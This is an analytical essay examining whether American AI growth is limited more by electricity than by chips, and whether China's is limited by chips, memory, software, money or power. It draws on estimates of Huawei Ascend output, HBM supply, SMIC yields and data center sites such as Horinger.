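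Customers who want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier this, and Wei seems well aware of it. In July, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he joked that every customer told him the truth about its needs but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said TSMC checks the progress of data centers, down to their buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in storage. He also said TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed the extra supply that a rival technology might bring.

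By October, investors were worried that AI companies would run short of power or money. TSMC answered that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for construction, electricity and its customers' finances (Park (2026), in the Korean report *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand*). It had sent a team to the United States to look at power supply and data center sites, and it expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow in the longer term, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (Zheng (2026), in the Chinese report *TSMC's quarterly profit hits a record*).

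TSMC had a motive to sound confident, because technology shares fell across Asia on the day it spoke. But it is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, and it would lose heavily if it could not sell the chips. TSMC cannot relieve the shortage quickly. An additional 3-nanometer factory that it announced in October will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to Zhang, in the Chinese report *TSMC earnings call*.

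Memory is also in short supply. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes growing bottlenecks in memory and packaging that affect access to AI chips and the price of cloud computing. In July, Wei said he envied memory companies their gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 86 percent. TSMC's was 67.7 percent. A memory shortage would produce margins as high as the memory companies', although their figure covers other kinds of memory as well as HBM.

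The makers of power equipment are doing well for the same reason. Bryant reports that Caterpillar and Bloom Energy are accumulating orders for on-site generation and that top electricians earn $750,000. Suppliers of both chips and power equipment are making unusual profits, which suggests that neither chips nor electricity is plentiful.

Nvidia's sales show no sign that buyers are running out of places to put chips. In November 2026, the company reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. It also raised its forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending January 2028 from 70 to 75 percent (Wheatley 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

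At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt, three months of such sales would fill about 4 gigawatts of IT power, more than a quarter of what Epoch AI counts across 96 large AI sites. The calculation is rough, because hardware prices have changed since Epoch AI made its estimate and Nvidia sells worldwide. But it shows roughly how quickly new data centers must be built and connected to power to keep chips from sitting unused.

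Strong chip orders don't prove that companies have power to spare, because a company short of power also wants chips that do more work per watt. But it would remove old chips to free up power for the new ones. If new chips were plentiful and power were the only shortage, such replacement should be common. Yet Nvidia says the H100s and H200s already installed are fully in use, and Bryant mentions replacement only as something companies could do.

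The sales figures could also be falsely reassuring. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week, finds it curious that chipmakers haven't warned about data center delays, and suggests that they may not know how much capacity developers are building. TSMC's inspections partly address this concern, but the company has not published site-by-site findings.

### Money and local opposition

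Some projects would stall even with enough chips and electricity. Bryant writes that borrowing costs are rising and lenders have become choosier, while some of the largest projects belong to companies with little experience. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, advertises contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centers, much of it for OpenAI, but none of its data centers is operating yet.

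Delays in getting power can cause financial trouble. The London startup Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to provide computing capacity to Anthropic. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to end the contract without liability, and Nscale would lose the revenue that was supposed to justify the investment. Because of this risk, a lender may refuse to finance a site that has no firm date for its power, and the project would appear in the statistics as short of money.

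Local opposition to data centers is often about electricity as well. Kennedy cites a Carnegie Mellon University estimate that data centers and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average American electricity bill by 8 percent by 2030, and by more than 25 percent in the highest-demand markets. He thinks the resulting backlash could slow AI more than any regulation. In Michigan, local permit delays, which neither new turbines nor new chips would fix, have already put a Microsoft project in doubt.

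### Which companies and places are short of power

Some companies have clearly run out of power before chips. Microsoft had done so in late 2025, according to its chief executive. xAI would have done so in Memphis if it had waited for the grid. Companies that have good sites and planned early may run out of chips first, as the cloud companies told Wei they had.

Power is also much scarcer in some regions than in others. Besides the long waits in Northern Virginia and the two data centers in Santa Clara that may stand empty for years, Kennedy mentions that the utility AEP Ohio paused new data center connections. Companies can avoid such places when training models, but they have less choice when serving customers, because they need fast network links to them. CSIS therefore expects Northern Virginia to remain the country's most important computing cluster despite its power shortage.

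The claim that electricity limits AI growth is too strong for the United States as a whole in 2026. Slow grid connections delay many sites and raise their costs, though nobody has published a count of idle chips that would show how many sites are affected. But TSMC can't make all the chips its customers want, old chips are still in use, and memory makers are earning high profits because supply is short. Most large American AI companies are probably short of electricity at some times and places and short of chips at others, since they order chips to match the buildings they expect to have. An extra shipment of chips would therefore help only some of them.

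This could change within two years, but forecasts conflict. Morgan Stanley expects the chips sold through 2028 to need far more electricity than American data centers will have available. TSMC, which has looked at the same data centers, expects the chip shortage to get worse in 2027.

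## Is Chinese AI growth really limited by chips?

The evidence that China is short of chips is stronger than the evidence that the United States is short of electricity. Analysts can estimate China's chip output from its supply of memory, and by autumn 2026 Chinese chipmakers were raising prices and rationing chips among their customers. It is harder to say how much of the shortage comes from American controls rather than a worldwide memory shortage, Beijing's import policy or a lack of money.

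### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output will rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. In 2026, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but the gap in computing power will be much larger because the average Nvidia chip is between six and seven times as fast. Huawei's chips will total 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and only 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

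Epoch AI estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source, matched each source to the Ascend chips that can use it, and calculated how many chips the memory would supply. The last column below counts each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 H100e and each older 910C as about 0.76.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
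| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, mostly from before the 2024 controls | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

To estimate how many 910Cs Huawei can make, for example, Epoch AI starts with the about 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese companies bought in the last months before the American ban took effect. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei would have used about 7.6 million, including those it lost to faulty packaging. Each 910C needs eight stacks and one package in five fails, so the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 chips. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM let Huawei save part of the stockpile in 2025.

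That stockpile should run out in 2026. More than a third of Huawei's compute this year depends on it, because the 910C has a higher rated speed than the newer 950.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It inferred them from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assuming the memory sold for $15 per gigabyte. If the price was higher, the same revenue would represent fewer chips.

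Other counts of Huawei's output are similar. The market research firm IDC counted about 812,000 Huawei chips in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half of 2026 (AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift*, 2026), so Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That looks ambitious, though Epoch AI is counting production, and some chips ship later.

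Official forecasts, by contrast, have been too low. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year (CEPA). Huawei made about four times as many, with the help of foreign memory and logic dies.

### Why memory is the first limit

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages would give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute, mostly because it would have more memory.

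CXMT has plenty of factory capacity but uses little of it for HBM. At the end of 2025 it was processing about 265,000 wafers a month, only about 5,000 of them for HBM, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect CXMT to process 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing an Ascend chip, so much of that increase would come too late to affect 2026 chip output.

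CXMT also loses most of the HBM it tries to make. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of the memory dies work and that 70 percent of the output survives stacking and packaging, which leaves about 25 percent. Stacking is difficult because thin dies crack or warp and a single bad bond can ruin a stack.

CXMT has little commercial reason to make more HBM, because ordinary memory currently earns it higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. Its operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, almost all of it from ordinary memory, and its listing prospectus did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to shift more wafers to HBM anyway, so the shortage depends partly on how much profit and ordinary memory output Beijing is willing to make CXMT give up.

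Reports disagree about how far CXMT has got. Digital Today reported in May that CXMT would devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice Wang and colleagues' figure. But Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. The dispute makes little difference to how Huawei's 2026 output compares with Nvidia's. Huawei's output would rise to about 4.3 percent of Nvidia's if Chinese HBM supplied twice as many 950DTs as Epoch AI assumes, and fall to 3.3 percent if it supplied none.

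Huawei's dealings with customers also suggest that memory is the main problem. It has asked some of them to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, according to a report in The Information relayed by Stan (2026) in *HBM smuggling*. Huawei therefore probably expects to have more processors than memory. It also plans to present an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK Hynix mass-produce (TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026)), but the design won't relieve the shortage until someone can manufacture it in quantity.

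Prices also suggest that chips are scarce in China. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300, which is rated about seven times as fast, at roughly $40,000. Reuters' sources attributed the increase to the cost of HBM, which is scarce worldwide. Chinese chipmakers that buy it on the grey market typically pay several times as much as buyers elsewhere, and that extra cost is probably due mostly to the export controls.

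With more HBM, Huawei could build more 950DTs and fewer 950PRs, since the two chips use the same logic dies. Each DT built in place of a PR would have 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth instead of 1.6, but the same arithmetic speed. To increase the total number of chips, Huawei would also need more logic dies from SMIC.

### How die size and defects limit SMIC

SMIC's manufacturing process is the second limit. Every wafer has tiny defects scattered across it, and a defect in the wrong place can ruin a die. A larger die is more likely to contain one. If the defects fall at random, the share of dies that work (the yield) is

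yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimeters with an assumed yield of 70 percent. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimeter. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

This probably explains why Huawei made the 950 smaller than its predecessor. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two of about 400. With the phone chip's defect density and no allowance for waste at the wafer's edge, the comparison works out as follows:

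| | Two 665 mm² dies | Two 400 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |
| Chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |

The smaller design gives more than three times as many chips per wafer. Each is about a third slower than a 910C, so the compute from each wafer roughly doubles. But a 950DT with 96 gigabytes uses about 13 percent more memory per H100e than a 910C, so Huawei saves SMIC's capacity but needs more memory, its scarcest component.

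SMIC's real yields on these dies are not public. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of 7-nanometer yields of 90 percent at TSMC and less than 50 percent at SMIC. The formula may be too pessimistic for AI chips, since designers can often switch off a faulty section of a large die and sell the rest. Even with perfect yields, SMIC would still have the disadvantage of lower transistor density.

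Epoch AI expects the speed of each chip to become a growing part of Huawei's problem by 2028, as Chinese HBM production expands.

### How much the other Chinese designers add

Huawei accounted for only about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies sold in 2025, according to IDC. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head sold 265,000, and Baidu's Kunlunxin and the Beijing company Cambricon sold 116,000 each. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX sold smaller numbers.

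These companies add less compute than you would expect from their sales. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of the compute from Chinese-designed chips. If that is right, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, which is under 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if the other Chinese designers combined matched Huawei in number and speed of chips, the total would be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's. Both percentages overstate China's output relative to America's, because they leave out Google and every other American designer.

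The research firm DIGITIMES puts Chinese companies' share higher, at about 13 percent of the world market for high-end AI accelerators in 2026, but it counts chips without adjusting for their speed. The other designers also compete with Huawei for memory. Epoch AI assumes they take a quarter of CXMT's HBM in 2026, so some of their growth would reduce Huawei's.

Chinese designers' rising share of their home market is weak evidence that the chip shortage is easing. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). The drop of more than 500,000 chips was about twice Huawei's gain over the same period. The Chinese government caused part of this drop, and so part of the shortage, by promoting domestic chips and requiring companies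 to get approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows.

### What Chinese AI developers say

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had 10 to 100 times the compute of Chinese ones. He said his side was "stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", which left little compute for research (eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026)). Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic about China's chances and thought Chinese developers also needed to take more risks in research.

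The most detailed account comes from leaked minutes of a meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI developer DeepSeek. In the minutes, Liang attributes every difference between Chinese and American AI, including differences in talent, to computing power. He says DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). If these are equal to H100s, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has more than fifty times as much compute. Liang also says Huawei is limited mainly by production capacity, not technology.

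DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine, and Bloomberg could not verify them. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had paused a funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks (Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). This makes it more likely that the minutes are at least roughly accurate. However, Liang was asking for money to buy computing power, so he had a reason to stress how little computing power he had.

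Liang reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users' requests, where he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei 950DTs. For training large models, he estimates that it does the work of eight to ten. Liang's remark about production capacity therefore understates the technical gap.

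The minutes also give reason to doubt that DeepSeek was desperate for Huawei's chips. Liang said larger internet companies needed them more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He said he was buying from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*).

### Weak software and what runs on Chinese chips

Another explanation for China's slower progress is that its chips are hard to use. Developers have complained that CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, crashes often and is poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

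Chinese chips now handle much more of China's AI computing. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in preview in April 2026, to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's customers need 3 to 10 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) a day, excluding its free chatbot. A fleet of 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion a day if most requests went to the smaller V4 Flash, or 3 to 5 trillion if all went to the larger V4 Pro. Such a fleet could therefore plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's paid traffic and much of its post-training, the later stages of training in which a model generates many trial answers. DeepSeek reportedly used Ascends for some of V4's training, but there is no good evidence that it used them for pre-training, the expensive first stage.

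The delivery company Meituan says it has done that. It reports training LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators without having to roll back to an earlier version. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham applied a standard rule, in which training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

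Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia H800, which suggests they were similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. Training the model on 50,000 of those would take about 33 days at 30 percent of their rated speed, allowing for failures. Cunningham considers the claim feasible, although Meituan has not published how long the run took and the model performs below the leading ones.

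Weak software therefore slows training on Huawei chips more than it prevents it. On paper, a GB300 is about five times as fast as a Huawei 950DT, but Cunningham estimates that it is eight to ten times as fast in training. By that estimate, the Huawei chip loses between a third and a half of its relative speed to communication delays, failures and other inefficiencies. Better software would recover some of that speed. Until then, developers need more Huawei chips for the same work, which makes the shortage worse.

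Cunningham estimates that developing a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, would take 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for much of a year. If they were all 950DTs, the version better suited to training, one such program would use between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Whether China is short of money instead

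Chinese companies also spend less on AI than American ones. Reuters puts China's market for AI chips at $50 billion, less than half of Nvidia's worldwide data center revenue in a single quarter of 2026. In the leaked minutes, Liang says that the largest models have 800 billion active parameters, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

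But low spending can result from the chip shortage as well as cause low compute. Suppliers were rationing chips while raising prices. Reuters reported that Iluvatar had doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, to 100,000 chips and had diverted some that it had meant to use itself. If money were the main limit, chips would go unsold and prices would fall.

DeepSeek's first funding round raised about $7.4 billion, enough to buy almost 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at the September price, excluding servers and buildings. Huawei had allocated it 16,000 Ascends. DeepSeek may not have wanted many more, but if it had tried to spend all the money on chips, it would mostly have taken them from other Chinese buyers. More money can increase the total available to China only by drawing in new supply, for example by paying CXMT enough to switch from ordinary memory to memory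 for AI chips, or by renting chips abroad.

### How data centers can stand idle during a chip shortage

Some Chinese data centers may be idle because they are waiting for chips, so the claim that China has overbuilt them does not necessarily contradict the view that chips limit its AI growth.

Other sites have chips that don't suit the work developers want to do. Suppose a country has 40 data centers with 1,000 chips each, the chips come from five designers, and only a quarter of them are busy. The country has 30,000 idle chips, but a lab that needs 20,000 identical chips in one fast network can't find them. Cunningham explains that Chinese accelerators differ in their software, communication systems and number formats, so developers can't simply join them into one training cluster. There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several brands.

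Chip ownership is also fragmented. In a partial transcript of his meeting, published by The Low Down, Liang says that China has far too many companies building foundation models, each doing the same work with a small share of the resources, while the United States has perhaps three. A company with a spare cluster may not want to lend it to a competitor.

Idle chips of this kind still have some value. Chinese platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can send separate jobs to different brands of chip, so scattered sites could run small experiments or handle users' requests, freeing the large, uniform clusters for training. Better coordination would give China more usable compute without new chips, though nobody has published a reliable figure for the idle capacity.

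Idle data centers are probably not strong evidence against a chip shortage. They would be only if they were full of good chips that nobody wanted, which is unlikely because chip prices have risen. Even the older Ascend 910C went from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September. A Chinese lab would therefore still gain a great deal from a shipment of fast, identical chips, even with half-empty data centers elsewhere in the country.

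## Can China make up for weaker chips with more electricity?

China can make up for part of its chips' weakness with more electricity. It has far more electricity than its AI chips can use, so it can run less efficient ones. Data centers using Huawei's chips currently need about two and a half times as much electricity as American ones for the same compute. But they also need about three times as many chips, and more electricity doesn't increase China's chip supply.

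### How much electricity China has added

China added 315 gigawatts of solar power and 119 gigawatts of wind power in 2025, both records, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Its total generating capacity rose 16.1 percent to 3,890 gigawatts, which implies an increase of about 540 gigawatts in one year. CSIS puts total American capacity at 1,318 gigawatts.

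Growth slowed in 2026. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, counted 250 gigawatts of new capacity in the first nine months, about two-thirds of it wind and solar. Total capacity was 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, up 10.9 percent from a year earlier, according to the Chinese report *Installed capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (National Business Daily, 2026).

These figures are for nameplate capacity, the most each plant can produce in good conditions. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and wind turbines depend on the weather. Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22 percent of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much electricity as a gigawatt of other plants. If the 434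 gigawatts of wind and solar added in 2025 perform like the rest, they will average about 70 gigawatts over a year.

Capacity that can run at any hour grew more slowly. Thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, rose by 6 percent to just over 1,500 gigawatts in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). That is an increase of about 85 gigawatts.

Some wind and solar power also goes to waste because grid operators limit what the plants deliver when local demand is too low or the power lines are full. This is called curtailment. According to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, the curtailment rate for solar was 6.6 percent in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9 percent a year earlier. In Tibet it was as high as 34 percent. Most of the best sites for wind and solar are in the west, far from the coastal cities that use the most power. In October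 2026 the National Energy Administration said China had 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines in operation, which can carry more than 340 gigawatts over long distances. The government wants 420 gigawatts of cross-country transmission by 2030.

The rest of the economy also needs much of the new supply. The China Electricity Council expects consumption to grow by 4 to 4.5 percent in 2026, which would add about 50 gigawatts to average demand. But supply seems to be growing faster than demand. The average Chinese power plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time. That was 214 hours less than in the same months of 2025, partly because of the growing share of solar plants, which run for fewer hours than coal plants.

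### Cheap power in the western provinces

Estimates of China's price advantage vary widely. Reuters cites Bank of America analysts who put China's industrial electricity price about 30 percent below the American price. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng Xin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites a Washington Post calculation that Chinese data centers pay about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a third of the American cost. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that could halve power bills for data centers that use Chinese chips.

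Since 2021 the government has encouraged companies to build data centers in the west under a plan called Eastern Data, Western Compute. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the energy plan for 2026 to 2030, released in June, treats computing as a source of demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power, whereas the previous plan treated data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and more will probably follow in Qinghai and Xinjiang. These regions also leave the largest share of their available wind and solar power unused.

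The new plan relies on "green direct connection", a dedicated power line from a wind or solar farm to a nearby user. By the end of September 2026, 24 provinces had published rules for these lines, but local authorities had approved only 12 of them for computing sites.

Moving west has drawbacks. Reuters reports that data links to the east have been too slow for services that must respond immediately, and that some of the new data centers use as little as 20 percent of their capacity. Training a model suits these places better because it doesn't require quick replies to distant users. Most data centers are still in and around the large eastern cities. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, quoted in Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?*, said that these cities have power supply problems and have restricted new data centers. A company that has to be near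 its customers can therefore be short of power even though China as a whole has plenty.

The load is manageable for the country as a whole. Feng and Zhao's *Powering China's data centres* forecasts that all Chinese data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use 479 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is about 55 gigawatts on average, less than the 70 gigawatts that the wind and solar plants built in 2025 alone should supply.

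### What Huawei gets for the extra power

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the best-known attempt to make up for weak chips with electricity. It links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system delivers about two-thirds more compute and draws about four times as much power. The right-hand column below scales the Huawei system down to match the compute of Nvidia's rack.

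| | CloudMatrix 384 relative to Nvidia's rack | At equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Power | About 4 times | 2.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times | 1.3 times |

The 910C needs more power partly because its manufacturing process is older, so each operation takes more energy. Spreading the work over more chips also uses more power because more data has to move between them.

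Making up for weaker chips takes less extra electricity for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating answers. CloudMatrix needs only about 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's rack for the same memory bandwidth.

The row for chips matters most because China is short of chips. Huawei needs about 230 of its chips to match 72 of Nvidia's, which is close to the three-to-one ratio that RAND estimated for the 910C and Nvidia's B200.

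CloudMatrix is also less Chinese than it looks, because its 910C chips contain foreign parts. SemiAnalysis says Huawei got around the American restrictions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

### What larger systems can't fix

Huawei plans much bigger systems, with 8,192 chips in late 2026 and 15,488 in late 2027. Adding chips increases a system's theoretical compute, but some of it goes unused if the chips can't exchange data quickly enough.

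In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to one another at the same time at 0.9 terabytes a second each. CloudMatrix does the same for 384 chips at 0.4 terabytes a second each. Epoch AI says that Huawei can't connect thousands of chips this way, so the 8,192-chip system has a layered network, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and 8 pods in total. Neighboring chips have fast connections, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second per chip, which is probably the total for both directions, or about 1 terabyte a second each way. A chip can send data into the network at that rate, but the data may reach a distant chip more slowly.

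Mixture-of-experts models, whose parameters are divided into many sub-networks called experts, suit this design well. With thousands of chips, each chip can hold fewer experts, and the messages between chips are small enough that low bandwidth between them matters less. The extra chips help much less with work that requires constantly moving large amounts of data across the whole system.

Larger systems also break down more often. CloudMatrix uses 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*. If each module failed once in 50 years on average (an invented figure), one of the 6,912 would fail about every two and a half days. In a system of 8,192 chips with as many modules per chip, one would fail about every three hours. Engineers can build in spare connections and regularly save a training run's progress,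 but both require extra equipment or time.

More electricity also can't fix immature software. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese labs have reorganized around the shortage of compute, and that part of the burden is the engineering time they spend adapting models to Chinese chips. Cunningham's estimates imply that the 950DT loses between a third and a half of its relative speed in training. If the 910C loses as much, matching the real training output of Nvidia's rack would take roughly four to five times the power, instead of 2.4 times, and correspondingly more chips.

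### The Horinger data center

Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a larger example of using more electricity to make up for weaker chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's size from satellite images of its rooftop cooling equipment, because nearly all the power that computers use turns into heat. The four finished AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, but only about 76 percent of the rack space in the area is in use, according to local reports. Adjusting for that gives about 216 megawatts, of which 170 were running in November 2026. The fourth building should open in December.

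Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened. They estimate that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100e. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the ratios below are rough.

| Site | Main chips | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
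| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,237 |
| Horinger, November 2026 | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 | 476 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | Ascend 910C and 950DT | 141,000 | 351 | 402 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | 189 |

The Abilene site, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, gets 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, according to Epoch AI's data. This is close to the ratio of 2.4 for CloudMatrix, as expected, since both compare the 910C with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

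Horinger's ratio falls by 2028 because of one new building. Epoch AI assumes that it will hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would add 37,000 H100e and 135 megawatts, or only 274 H100e per megawatt. The 950DT has a lower rated arithmetic speed than the older 910C because Huawei needed smaller dies, and in these estimates each one needs slightly more power. But its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes a second instead of about 3.2. Measured by memory bandwidth per megawatt, the new building would be about as good as the old ones, so the falling ratio doesn't mean that the whole site is getting less useful.

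Measuring compute in H100e is even more misleading for the Zhangbei site. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gives it less than half of Horinger's compute per megawatt, even though it uses Nvidia chips. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with the export rules but kept its memory fast, so the chip is much better at answering users than its H100e score suggests. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also warns against judging chips by operations per second alone.

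The extra power costs Horinger's owner little. One H100e takes about 2.1 kilowatts there and 0.8 kilowatts at Abilene. Over five years of constant use, before cooling, the electricity costs about $2,800 at the Chinese price of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and $3,200 at an American price of 9 cents. If Chinese power were only 30 percent cheaper than American power, the Chinese bill would be about $5,800. The chips cost more than the electricity in either country. At September's price of about $16,000 for a 910C, one H100e costs roughly $21,000 in Huawei's chips, compared with $16,000 in Nvidia's B300s. Cheap electricity can therefore offset all or most of the cost of the 910C's inefficiency, but the price of the chips still makes Chinese compute more expensive.

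China's biggest AI sites draw much less power than America's, though they should draw more if China were making up for weak chips with electricity on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts three American sites at between 824 and 1,037 megawatts of IT power, while Horinger, one of the largest in China, has 170 megawatts. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 907,000 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would together need about 1.4 gigawatts, which is less than the combined power of the two largest American sites.

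China will probably need even more electricity to make up for its weaker chips in the future. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Even if the real gain is half that and Huawei's efficiency doesn't change, the power China needs for the same compute would rise from 2.6 times the American amount to about 7 times. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, but Epoch AI expects most of that to come from putting more silicon in each package, which doesn't improve efficiency much.

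### Z.ai's one-gigawatt site

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the AI developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had built a data center of about 1 gigawatt that uses only Chinese chips. At full capacity, it would be by far the largest known AI site in China. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) says part of the site was already running and Z.ai would use the site to train its leading models.

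The report has only one source, who is unnamed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, that person didn't disclose the data center's location, cost or chip supplier, though Z.ai's earlier models suggest the supplier is Huawei.

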